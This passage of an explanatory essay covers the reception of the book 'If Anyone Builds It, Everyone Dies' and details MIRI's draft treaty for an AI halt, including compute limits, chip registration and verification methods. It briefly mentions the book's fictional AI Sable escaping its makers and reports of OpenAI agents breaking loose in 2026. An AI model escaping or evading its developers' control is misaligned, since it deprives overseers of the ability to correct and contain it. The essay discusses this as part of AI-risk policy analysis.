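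Some of the endorsements on the book's website stop well short of agreeing with its thesis. Jon Wolfsthal, who had advised President Obama on nuclear weapons, found the case for near-certain annihilation compelling. But Shanahan was sceptical that AI's present course would lead to extinction, though he allowed that his scepticism might be a failure of imagination. The security expert Bruce Schneier recommended the book to both sceptics and believers, and LessWrong users pointed out that in 2023 he had denied that AI posed a risk of human extinction. The actor Patton Oswalt wrote that it was "too late to stop it" and that people should demand guardrails, which is nearly the opposite of what the book asks for.

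A commenter on Bourgon's post objected that endorsements are filtered evidence, because a publisher can approach any number of famous people, most of whom know little about the subject, and print only the favourable replies. An employer can still learn something from a job applicant's references, since the applicant has to choose from a short list of people who know them well. A MIRI employee answered that MIRI had not sent out that many copies and had received few negative reactions, though some people who never replied may have disliked the book.

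Another commenter agreed that the endorsements were very weak evidence that the book was right, but thought they showed that respectable people had become more willing to be associated with its subject. The user who had helped reach Bernanke doubted this, and guessed that the book would have received roughly the same endorsements in 2021. If so, MIRI had gained more from finally writing for a general audience than from any change in opinion. Bourgon also found that many members of Congress, officials and their staff would not comment publicly, often after praising the book in private.

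### Political friends and enemies

After publication, the book's admirers included Steve Bannon, Whoopi Goldberg and the centre-left commentator Matt Yglesias. Yudkowsky and colleagues recalled that Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, held up a copy in Congress in January 2026. People who agree on little else can evidently share a fear of AI. It is less clear that they agree on what to do about it, since someone can praise the book's warning without supporting a treaty.

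Sending politicians the book does not guarantee that they read it either. Before the launch, a commenter on Soares's announcement noted that a think tank had recently delivered its new book to all 535 congressional offices. Another commenter replied that this was common in Washington and that many such books ended up in charity shops. The second commenter had one at home with the letter to the congressman still inside.

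The book also drew hostility. The Nation (2026), in an article on defence companies' advertisements in the Washington Metro, quoted a spokesperson for a pro-defence project who wanted more of them and said the last thing Washington needed was another advertisement for "some dumb book" like this one. In April The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that people in the AI industry, including OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, were blaming "doomers" for a Molotov cocktail attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A blog account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book, but the post is weak evidence that the book inspired the attack. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, also blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. His claim implies that the warnings were influencing the public, but people in the industry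 have an interest in blaming its unpopularity on their critics.

### The reviews

Many of the reviewers who rejected the argument enjoyed the writing. In New Scientist, Jacob Aron called the book "extremely readable" but considered its argument fatally flawed, and wanted people to work on problems such as climate change instead. Ian Leslie had a lot of fun with it in The Observer, but was not convinced that superintelligence was imminent, or that it would probably destroy humanity if it came. In The Times Literary Supplement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the book thoughtful and entertaining but deeply flawed. He thought the situation was worrying, though much less so than Yudkowsky and Soares claimed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, he advised readers neither to panic nor to dismiss it. Adam Becker disliked the style as well as the argument. He wrote in The Atlantic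 that the book was rambling and condescending, and that Yudkowsky and Soares had failed to make a scientific case based on evidence.

David Shariatmadari's mostly favourable review in The Guardian, *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), brought up Yudkowsky's record of predictions. The book lists disasters that people ignored until too late, and Shariatmadari responded with predictions of disaster that never came true, including Yudkowsky's own prediction that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. But he added that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. A bad record is a reason to trust Yudkowsky's confidence less, but readers still have to judge the argument for themselves.

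Other critics objected mainly to the style or the authors. Stephen Marche, in The New York Times, compared the book to a Scientology manual, and reading it to being stuck in a room with annoying students on their first mushroom trip. He also complained that it did not define superintelligence. Scott Alexander, a blogger who had endorsed the book, called the review remarkably bad and noted that the definition is on page 4. Gareth Watkins wrote in the New Statesman that it was not a serious book. Grace Byron, in The Washington Post, thought it was a polemic that gave only vague instructions and read like the work of "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored". *Book Review*, a sympathetic piece in the AI policy publication Transformer, described it as a warning that should wake people up but also as a chore to read. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*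 was impatient with this kind of criticism, because all that mattered about such a claim was whether it was true.

Fewer reviewers focused on the remedy. Steven Levy, in Wired, doubted that AI would kill everyone and found the proposals for preventing it even less plausible, though he could not be sure the book was wrong. A Spectator reviewer, in *The end is nigh*, thought that enforcing a ban by military strikes would quite possibly start a nuclear war, and asked whether China would really accept an American attack on North Korea over AI research. Critics had made much the same objection to Yudkowsky's article in TIME. Paul Wood, also writing for The Spectator, called the book important and thought people could still decide to end the race. Tom Whipple of The Times found the danger credible but saw no way to avoid it, and could only hope that Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong. His reaction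 is a problem for MIRI, because readers who accept the danger may still think a halt is impossible.

The book also received plenty of unqualified praise. Kevin Canfield recommended it in the San Francisco Chronicle, and The New Yorker and The Guardian named it one of the year's best books. Kirkus Reviews and Booklist, which many booksellers and librarians use to choose stock, were enthusiastic. Publishers Weekly took the warning seriously but noted that the book gave little space to opposing views, as the commenter on Soares's announcement had feared.

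The title probably both helped and hurt. MIRI's supporters on LessWrong thought a former Fed chairman's endorsement was startling because the title was so stark, and that nobody would notice the same endorsement on a book with a timid title. In *Book review*, a post on an environmental blog, Williams (2026) called the title hyperbolic and had not planned to read the book, though he eventually did.

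### Attention in 2026

In December 2025 MIRI wrote that journalists covering the AI industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence. But three months later, the introduction to a Canadian podcast, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), said that people had moved on since 2023 and were using AI for work, school and planning their children's birthday parties. Both accounts may have been right, since most people who use a chatbot do not read articles about the company that makes it. Soares, the podcast's guest, had also taken questions at the University of Texas at Austin in February, hosted by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, another of the book's endorsers, according to Aaronson's announcement (2026).

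The subject was back in the news by September, when several AI researchers and executives warned within a week that AI could kill everyone in the next decade. The news site Zeteo commissioned essays from both sides. Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, argued for alarm, and the technology critic Paris Marx wrote the sceptical reply. Soares called everyone's death "the most likely outcome" of building superintelligence with current techniques, a slightly less absolute claim than the book's title. He added that a weaker view had become mainstream among AI researchers, namely that rushing to build superintelligence carried at least a 10% chance of extinction.

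On 16 September, a day after the essay appeared, Yudkowsky and colleagues celebrated the book's first anniversary, and "still being alive", by giving away 1,000 electronic copies. They covered its reception in a few lines and then described what had happened in AI since. In the spring Anthropic had found that its Mythos model could hack as well as a nation state. Agents at OpenAI had begun breaking loose in May, two months before the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI admitted this only at the end of July, and in August it emerged that the incident was much worse than it had appeared from the first announcements.

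These events may also have changed how people read the book. In December 2025, Kraus found the story of Sable, the AI that secretly escapes its makers, unrealistic. Linß (2026) reviewed the German edition for a Catholic news agency in *Maschine gegen Mensch* and found it disturbing how much of the story resembled reality. That review appeared in September 2026, amid reports of AI agents doing things nobody had trained them to do. The two reviewers might have disagreed even without these events.

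### Did it change people's minds?

The book changed some readers' minds. The reviewer cipher had found the first 49 pages simplistic but reported in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2* being won over later in the book, though still with criticisms. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. But people who liked the book had more reason to tell MIRI so, and politicians can praise a book out of politeness without acting on it.

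LessWrong users were unsure how outsiders were reacting to the book. To help, one reader posted *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*. This reader had not thought much about AI risk but already read Scott Alexander's blog, and picked up the book because of his review. Someone with no connection to these circles would have been less likely to hear of the book and much less likely to post a reaction on LessWrong.

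In a discussion under Soares's announcement, one commenter had noticed that ordinary people often listened to the case that AI threatens human extinction, said it was neat, and started talking about the weather. Another thought this was reasonable, because people hear alarming claims about politics, health and money all the time and cannot check most of them. They therefore wait until others around them take a claim seriously before they act on it. If this is right, Bernanke's or Goldberg's support could help MIRI a great deal, even though neither is an expert on AI.

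As evidence of the book's effect, MIRI reported that friends and strangers seemed more aware of the danger and that its meetings with policymakers were more productive than a year before. It thought it was too early to assess the effect with confidence, and planned to hire someone to measure which arguments and formats worked. Testing this would require both a before-and-after survey, like the one on Yudkowsky's TIME article, and a similar group of people who had not read the book, because many non-readers would probably also have become more worried after the summer of 2026.

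## What would MIRI's proposed agreement forbid, and for how long?

MIRI's technical governance team has drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, well below what developers used for the leading models of 2025. It would also put nearly all AI chips under supervision and forbid research into better ways of training general-purpose AI. The agreement would have no end date, and the draft, though exact about the limits, is vague about when to lift them. The team thinks the halt might have to last for decades. The limits would achieve less with every year that governments wait to adopt them.

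### Four courses for the world

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, published in May 2025, team members Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher explained why they wanted a halt. They compared four courses the world might take and rated each for four dangers: AI systems escaping human control, people misusing AI, war between great powers, and "lock-in", in which something bad, such as a worldwide dictatorship, becomes permanent.

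| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements. In a US national project, the government would race to build superintelligence first and use it to stop rival projects. Barnett and Scher trace this idea to the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The government would have to stay ahead of China, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid a war, align the superintelligence, and then not abuse its power. If each of these had an independent 80% chance of going well, all five would go well only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

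Light regulation, much like that of 2025, would leave companies racing one another. Barnett and Scher doubt that governments would tolerate this once AI mattered to their armed forces. In the fourth course, countries hold back because each threatens to sabotage the others' projects. This works only while governments can see what their rivals are building and can sabotage it in time. The projects' security would have to keep out terrorists but still let in foreign spies.

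Barnett and Scher rate a halt best, but they rate it as if governments had already agreed to one and were enforcing it. They list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks, but their ratings don't include the chance that governments try to halt and fail, which would put the world back on one of the other courses.

Because governments were not ready for a halt, Barnett and Scher asked them first to "preserve the option to halt" by building the off switch. People who do not fear misalignment might also want an off switch, because the power to find and shut down a dangerous project would help against terrorists. The simplest version might cover only the United States.

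They divide the halt into an emergency response, if one is necessary, a short pause of months or years, and a moratorium that could last for decades. The United States could begin the pause alone, to show other countries that it was serious. Scher and colleagues later estimated that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into such a pause. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

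### The limit on training

Barnett, Scher and their colleagues David Abecassis and Brian Abeyta turned this preference into a legal text in November 2025. They presented it at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in 2026, and the proceedings appeared that July. They offer the text as an example for negotiators to improve.

An executive council, consisting at first of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by unanimous decision. A technical body would do the daily work and could propose changes to the limits, but either country could veto them. The limits on training in Scher and colleagues' draft are as follows:

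| Training run | Rule | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval necessary | Up to two weeks |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code and data in advance, and US and Chinese inspectors must both approve | Two weeks to four years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than four years |
| Further training of an already trained model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | More than five months |

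The times follow from the speed of the chip. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and in practice a developer might manage to use half of that. Sixteen of them therefore perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

and reach the two main limits after

10²² ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 × 10⁶ seconds, or about two weeks

10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years.

Scher and colleagues give times half as long, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume that the developer uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as the more precise 16-bit numbers assumed here. The draft counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so a developer who used 8-bit numbers would finish sooner but could not do more training.

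With approval, a developer could train a model with 100 billion parameters on a trillion fragments of text (about 6 × 10²³ FLOP). But the ban would cover some models that already trailed the best in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, took about 5 × 10²⁴. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a training run at the limit would cost only about a million dollars. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

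People could keep using models that predate the agreement, whatever their size. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP existed in mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them, so governments could not realistically stop people from running them. The separate limit on further training would prevent developers from turning an old model into a much more capable one.

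The team would have preferred to limit what models can do, but developers can only learn that after training, when it may be too late. The draft limits computation instead, because developers can calculate it beforehand. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but inspectors cannot test for that ability in a model that does not yet exist. The draft therefore treats any unauthorised training run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

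Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take. The team admits that the world would be "taking a gamble" that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to build superintelligence with the methods and data available when the agreement starts. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. This uncertainty is a good reason to choose a low limit, but not to choose 10²⁴ over 10²³ or 10²⁵, and the team says it is not attached to its numbers.

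### The limit on chips

Developers could evade a limit on training if they had enough chips that nobody knew about. The draft therefore requires governments to put every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s into a declared site that inspectors can visit. Governments would have 120 days from the start of the agreement to find and register these clusters. As calculated above, anyone with a smaller cluster would need years to reach the banned level.

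Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A well-funded university laboratory might have about that many, but hardly any private individual does. The owners of large data centres could keep their chips in place and continue to run existing models on them. A laboratory with a few dozen chips might have to move them to a larger site and use them over the internet, as many cloud computing customers already do.

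Factories could keep making AI chips under supervision, but members could normally sell them only to other members. The executive council could also cap yearly production to prevent any country from stockpiling chips, then leaving the agreement and racing ahead.

The team changed the definition of a cluster in April 2026. The original covered computing power and connection speed, but someone could have secretly trained a model across a network of small clusters, each below the limit. As MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains, the definition now also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of such a network and makes it five times as large, so it would be much easier to find.

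### Why research has to stop too

The limits on training and chips would soon stop working if researchers kept finding better methods. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation necessary for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would after three years be worth

10²⁴ × 3³ = 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

at the starting year's methods. By 2025 only about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and MIRI notes that GPT-4 was the first of them. Three years of ordinary progress would thus let a developer legally train a model that had once required a run on the scale of GPT-4's.

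The limit on chips would fail in the same way. To keep the same control over what people could build, governments would have to cut the permitted cluster size by two-thirds each year, from 16 H100s to about 0.2 after four years. An H100 is only three to ten times as powerful as most home computers, so by then inspectors would have to monitor people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

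Algorithmic progress may be much faster than this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several estimates of about three- or fourfold a year. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes improvements made after the main training run, estimates 16- to 60-fold. After one year at those rates, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the year before. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different statistical assumptions can change some of these estimates by almost a factor of ten.

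Epoch AI also suggests that most of the gains may come from better training data rather than better algorithms, which would make a ban harder to write. The draft's definition of training methods includes selecting and generating data, but a government could identify a new algorithm more easily than it could decide when a collection of text was too good to allow.

Scher and colleagues worry about sudden breakthroughs as well as steady progress. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at once. A similar discovery could make the limits obsolete with little warning. Someone might also find a way to build AI with far less computation than present methods need, and then counting chips would hardly help.

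The draft agreement would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered computers, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this research and allow the rest under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish the banned research, or let anyone in their territory do so. Developers could use only techniques on an approved list in training runs above 10²² FLOP. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

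Scher and colleagues write that they are "not excited" about restricting research, and they hope that few people outside AI would notice. Many people who work in AI would notice the restrictions. The team estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

As a precedent for banning the publication of AI research, MIRI's proposal cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. It is still unclear whether that rule is compatible with the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide. A ban on publishing AI research would probably face the same challenge, and it would be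 harder to carry out because many private companies already have much of the relevant knowledge.

### Getting there in stages

MIRI does not expect governments to sign all of this at once. Scher and colleagues describe a possible six-stage route, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential systems. This would build on a 2024 understanding between the two countries about keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons. Both countries would also start tracking chips within their borders and paying for research on how to verify compliance with an agreement. In the second stage, they would set up direct lines between senior officials, tell each other every year about their most important AI systems, and give notice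 of very large training runs.

The third stage is negotiation and joint trials of the inspection methods. The agreement takes effect only in the fourth. In the fifth, the world uses the time to work on alignment and on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power. In the sixth, it builds superintelligence safely.

The early stages would cost little, and a government could justify them without believing that AI might cause human extinction. They would also provide much of the off switch, meaning the capacity to halt AI development. But none of the first three stages would require anyone to stop training larger models, and Scher and colleagues give no timetable. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, each year spent on confidence-building would make the eventual limit on training three times as permissive in practice.

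### When would the halt end?

The agreement would have no end date, and a conference would review it every three years. Neither the United States nor China could relax the limits without the other's consent.

Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting the halt. Researchers would need a record of solving alignment problems over several years, and experts would have to agree that the researchers' methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls against misuse. They might also set up a single, cautious project under worldwide supervision to develop the technology. World leaders could add other conditions, for instance about unemployment.

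These conditions don't specify, among other things, how many years of success are enough or who counts as an expert. A country that wanted to resume could declare that researchers had met them, while one that benefited from the halt could deny it indefinitely. The problem extends beyond MIRI's draft. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed existing agreements and possible conditions because it was still unclear what should decide when to relax limits on AI.

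The first condition could also be harder to meet if Yudkowsky is right that success with weak systems is little evidence of success with powerful ones. During the halt, researchers could practise only on fairly weak systems and on models from before the agreement. On his view, even a long and excellent record with these would not show that it was safe to resume. Expert agreement would then have to rest mostly on theory and could take much longer to achieve.

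Scher and colleagues think a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They do not insist that it last for decades, but they think leaders should prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Governments could always end it early. Even if someone solved alignment quickly, governments would still need years to deal with the other problems.

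The halt might also end badly if leaders suspected that a secret project was close to superintelligence. They would have to weigh the danger of that project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but during those months it would have to disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or hand them over to the council's control. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond what they found in earlier treaties. They admit that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. It is even harder to imagine the United States or China dismantling its own chip factories because it had decided to leave.

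### Smarter people first

Yudkowsky and Soares instead want to use the halt to make people smarter before anyone attempts alignment. Bourgon's 2024 strategy update gives the example of uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer.

One attraction of enhancing people is that they would start with human motives and would have spent a lifetime among other people. Engineers have to give a machine its goals, and MIRI thinks they do not know how. If alignment is too hard for today's researchers, enhanced researchers might also solve it sooner than several more generations of ordinary ones.

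But enhancement would depend on science that does not yet exist. Nobody can upload a human mind. If scientists instead learned to produce much more intelligent children by genetic means, those children would still need about twenty-five years to grow up and train as researchers. The plan therefore requires a long halt even if everything goes well. It also creates a new problem of trust, since a government that feared a rival's AI might fear a rival's geniuses almost as much, especially if they were uploads that could run fast and copy themselves. And a mind altered enough to be far more intelligent might not keep its original motives.

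The draft agreement does not make enhancement a condition for ending the halt, and could hinder it. Scher and colleagues want to be able to restrict other routes to superintelligence, such as connectomics, the mapping of connections between brain cells. Mind uploading would probably need very detailed maps of this kind. The ban on better AI chips might also make an uploaded mind harder to run. A government that wanted to follow Yudkowsky and Soares's plan would have to negotiate exceptions for the research that plan depends on.

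### What would people give up?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would have major drawbacks. It would block useful AI that companies could otherwise build, end the American lead in the technology, and hurt industry and financial markets. Inspectors might also leak secrets.

Their main reply is that these losses are small compared with even a 10% risk of extinction, and that societies refuse to accept far lower risks from nuclear power. The agreement would also keep many of the benefits of AI, because people could still use existing models and developers could build specialised ones. The team considered proposing the destruction of the world's AI chips, which would have greatly slowed any country that tried to break the agreement, but decided against it partly because the chips are so useful.

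This reply is strong for anyone who accepts the 10% figure and believes a halt would remove most of the risk, but weaker for someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely or that most of the benefits will come from the general-purpose models the agreement would hold back. Many people waiting for a cure would also die before a halt of several decades ended, so they would bear much of the harm while people not yet born would get much of the benefit.

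Governments might also abuse the agreement. It would concentrate chips in places they supervise and let officials inspect training runs and track what researchers do. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course carries "far greater" authoritarian risk, because whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence could gain unrivalled power. They think one to ten people might control it if a private company built it. They add that the US government already has broad surveillance powers, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts publication of nuclear research. Defining the new powers narrowly in law, using them openly and sharing control among several countries could limit abuse.

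The argument about superintelligence is persuasive if someone is likely to align one. But MIRI thinks nobody is, and a misaligned superintelligence would not make its owners dictators. So on MIRI's view, the best defence of the agreement is that it prevents extinction, even if it makes some governments more oppressive. Barnett and Scher were also more cautious in their earlier table than in the reply, giving a halt and light regulation the same medium rating for bad lock-in.

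Another objection is that people have managed most dangerous technologies by building defences and adapting. Scher and colleagues think this would fail for some weapons that are much easier to use than to stop, possibly including biological ones. Even where good defences are possible, they may come too late. For example, AI might eventually help engineers secure every power grid against hackers, but hackers could use it to attack the grids first.

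### Why would China sign?

Scher and colleagues' proposal offers China several reasons to join, even though China is behind the United States in AI and a freeze might keep it there. China would have a veto equal to America's, its own inspectors at large training runs anywhere in the coalition, and the right to check compliance with its own intelligence services. The United States would give up the chance to use its lead. Members would also have a presumption in favour of buying AI chips from one another. That would be a major change for China after years of American export controls, and many Americans would object to it for that reason.

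The most important reason is fear. In his post "The Coalition", Abecassis compares the agreement to a military alliance between former enemies who face an urgent common threat. Britain and the Soviet Union formed one in 1941 after more than twenty years of hostility, but by then Germany had bombed London and invaded Russia, so neither government needed convincing of the danger. Superintelligence is still a forecast, and each side may hope to turn it into a weapon. The comparison shows that rivals can cooperate once they are afraid, but it doesn't show that arguments alone will frighten them.

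Taiwan is a further difficulty, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to the treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles and lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities. It could do the same with an AI agreement, without Beijing having to recognise it as a state.

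Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They think both would agree if their leaders understood the danger. MIRI's May 2026 summary of the draft adds that political will often seems absent until it suddenly appears, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. That is true of some treaties, but many others never found support, and a near miss could instead lead each government to try to build better AI than the other.

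### Why not wait?

Scher and colleagues argue against letting AI improve for a few more years and stopping when the danger is clearer, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. They also want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model. After that, governments would have to control how people used the model as well as control training, which would take much more intrusive inspections. Controlling use would be especially important for AI that can do AI research, since it could find the better methods that the agreement is meant to prevent.

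The agreement would let people keep whatever models existed on the day it started, so it is most practical if those models are harmless. Scher and colleagues thought that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up progress towards superintelligence much. But in November 2025 MIRI cited anecdotal evidence that AI was beginning to speed up AI development significantly inside AI companies. Each year of delay in starting the agreement would leave more capable models in use.

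Delay would create other problems too. Chips would spread to more places, and governments that came to see AI as decisive in war might build secret data centres. Companies have also found that a model can give better answers by doing more computation while it runs, which does not count towards a limit on training. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) studied that trend for a MIRI fellowship in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. In *The Closing Window*, a paper that MIRI summarised in July 2026, Barnett considers how such developments could make effective restrictions unworkable. He asks governments to start tracking chips, develop ways to check an agreement, and share more information between the United States and China. These are much the same steps as in the first stage of the draft's route.

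When the team chose its limits in November 2025, it imagined that the agreement would take effect in one to two years. By December 2026, a year had passed without an agreement. If training methods had become three times as efficient in that year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could now match a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP from a year earlier. That is about the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in 2025. At MIRI's higher estimates of improvement, the same run could match earlier runs of 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The texts MIRI published in May and July 2026 nevertheless kept the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP.

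Scher and colleagues believe that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that further advances could make it insufficient. The technical body could lower the limit on training, though that would also stop more harmless work. It could also lower the limit on chips, but they already expect clusters of fewer than a hundred chips to be hard to find. Governments that wait for clearer evidence may therefore need a stricter agreement than this one.

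## Could such an agreement be verified and enforced?

Governments could probably check the largest data centres within months of signing if they let each other's inspectors in. Small groups of chips would be much harder to find, and forbidden research would be even harder to detect. Enforcement would be weakest against the United States and China, because each could veto formal action against itself and could exceed the limit on training within hours of expelling the inspectors.

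*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), written for MIRI by Scher and Thiergart, surveys dozens of possible methods and estimates how long each would take to prepare. Thiergart is the research manager who had objected to MIRI's new priorities. The paper assumes that governments want an agreement and that any violator would be a state willing to spend billions of dollars. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues outside MIRI, mostly at the think tank RAND, draws on interviews with 18 specialists. The methods it covers could check compliance with several possible rules, including a halt. The two groups drew on each other's work, so their shared conclusions are weaker evidence than those of two independent studies would be.

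### Finding the chips that already exist

Millions of AI chips are already in use, and nobody has kept a central record of them. Each government would have to find the clusters in its own territory and convince its rivals that it had not hidden any. Scher and colleagues propose requiring owners to report their clusters. Officials would then compare the reports with the sales records of chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei. Governments could also buy chips from their owners, offer cheap electricity at supervised sites, and run sting operations against smugglers.

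Foreign governments would need evidence that did not depend on their rival's honesty. One H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts even before cooling. Satellites can see the power lines and the waste heat of a site that size. Inspectors could then visit any building with such a large supply, including aluminium smelters, which need similar power lines. Smaller clusters leave fewer traces, as Scher and colleagues' estimates show:

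| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit | When governments would register it | Use of satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 2 years | Second year | None |

The times assume training with 8-bit numbers, which is faster. On this schedule, governments would register most of the smaller clusters at about the time those clusters could first complete a banned training run. But the smallest clusters would need far longer to complete one than the 120 days the draft agreement allows for registering all of them.

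Smuggled chips are a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If inspectors missed 1% of the lower figure, somebody could combine those 1,000 chips into a cluster that could reach the limit in 12 days.

Chips could also report their own location. Servers at known places would send a chip a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres. The chip signs its reply with a secret number, so the method works only if that number stays secret. Scher and Thiergart expected location checks to take two to four years to prepare, while inspectors could start counting chips in declared data centres within a year. Neither method finds chips that a government is determined to hide. To find those, other countries would depend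 on spies and on people who worked at the secret site.

### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are much easier to track, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could count the chips at the factory, follow them through testing and assembly, and confirm that they reached a declared site. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a government would give two weeks' notice before anyone moved AI chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

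Baker and colleagues propose something similar, in which inspectors would check random samples of chips from manufacture to disposal. The inspectors would need access to factories and warehouses, but not to anyone's models or data. Most of the methods are old. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, for example, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of each other's former missile factories for thirteen years, weighing the larger vehicles that left and sometimes X-raying them.

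China's growing chip industry makes verification harder because it depends less on the few foreign suppliers that inspectors would watch. Tracking new chips also would not account for those made earlier. Inspectors would soon supervise far more chips than they had missed, but the missed chips would remain just as dangerous.

### Checking what the chips compute

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to make sure that the owners are running existing models and not training new ones. This is difficult because both activities use the same basic arithmetic. Reading the code would work today, but it would reveal some of companies' and armed forces' most valuable secrets to foreigners. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that governments can make up for missing technology by granting more access. Governments that grant less access will have to wait longer for new equipment.

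One method that needs little access is to limit the connections between chips. Engineers would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Groups that train a model together must keep exchanging corrections to its parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, each exchange is about 200 gigabytes. A group that only answers users' questions sends and receives text, and a million words take up about 6 megabytes. Slow connections would therefore let the groups answer questions but make training across groups impractical. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could introduce such limits within a year, using cameras and inspections to check that nobody changed the cables. The limits would obstruct harmless work with images and video, and they may stop working as researchers get better at training models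 over slow connections.

Inspectors could also measure how much power the chips use while running an approved program, and later check only that the pattern stays the same. They would need to see the code only at the start. Scher and Thiergart thought this could be ready in under two years. Researchers have identified programs from such measurements, but not when the computers' owner was trying to fool them.

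A third approach is accounting. The owner keeps a log of everything the chips do, and inspectors rerun random parts of it on computers that both sides trust. They then add up the verified work to see whether enough time is left over for a banned training run. For example, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, 360,000 chip-hours remain, enough for

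360,000 × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

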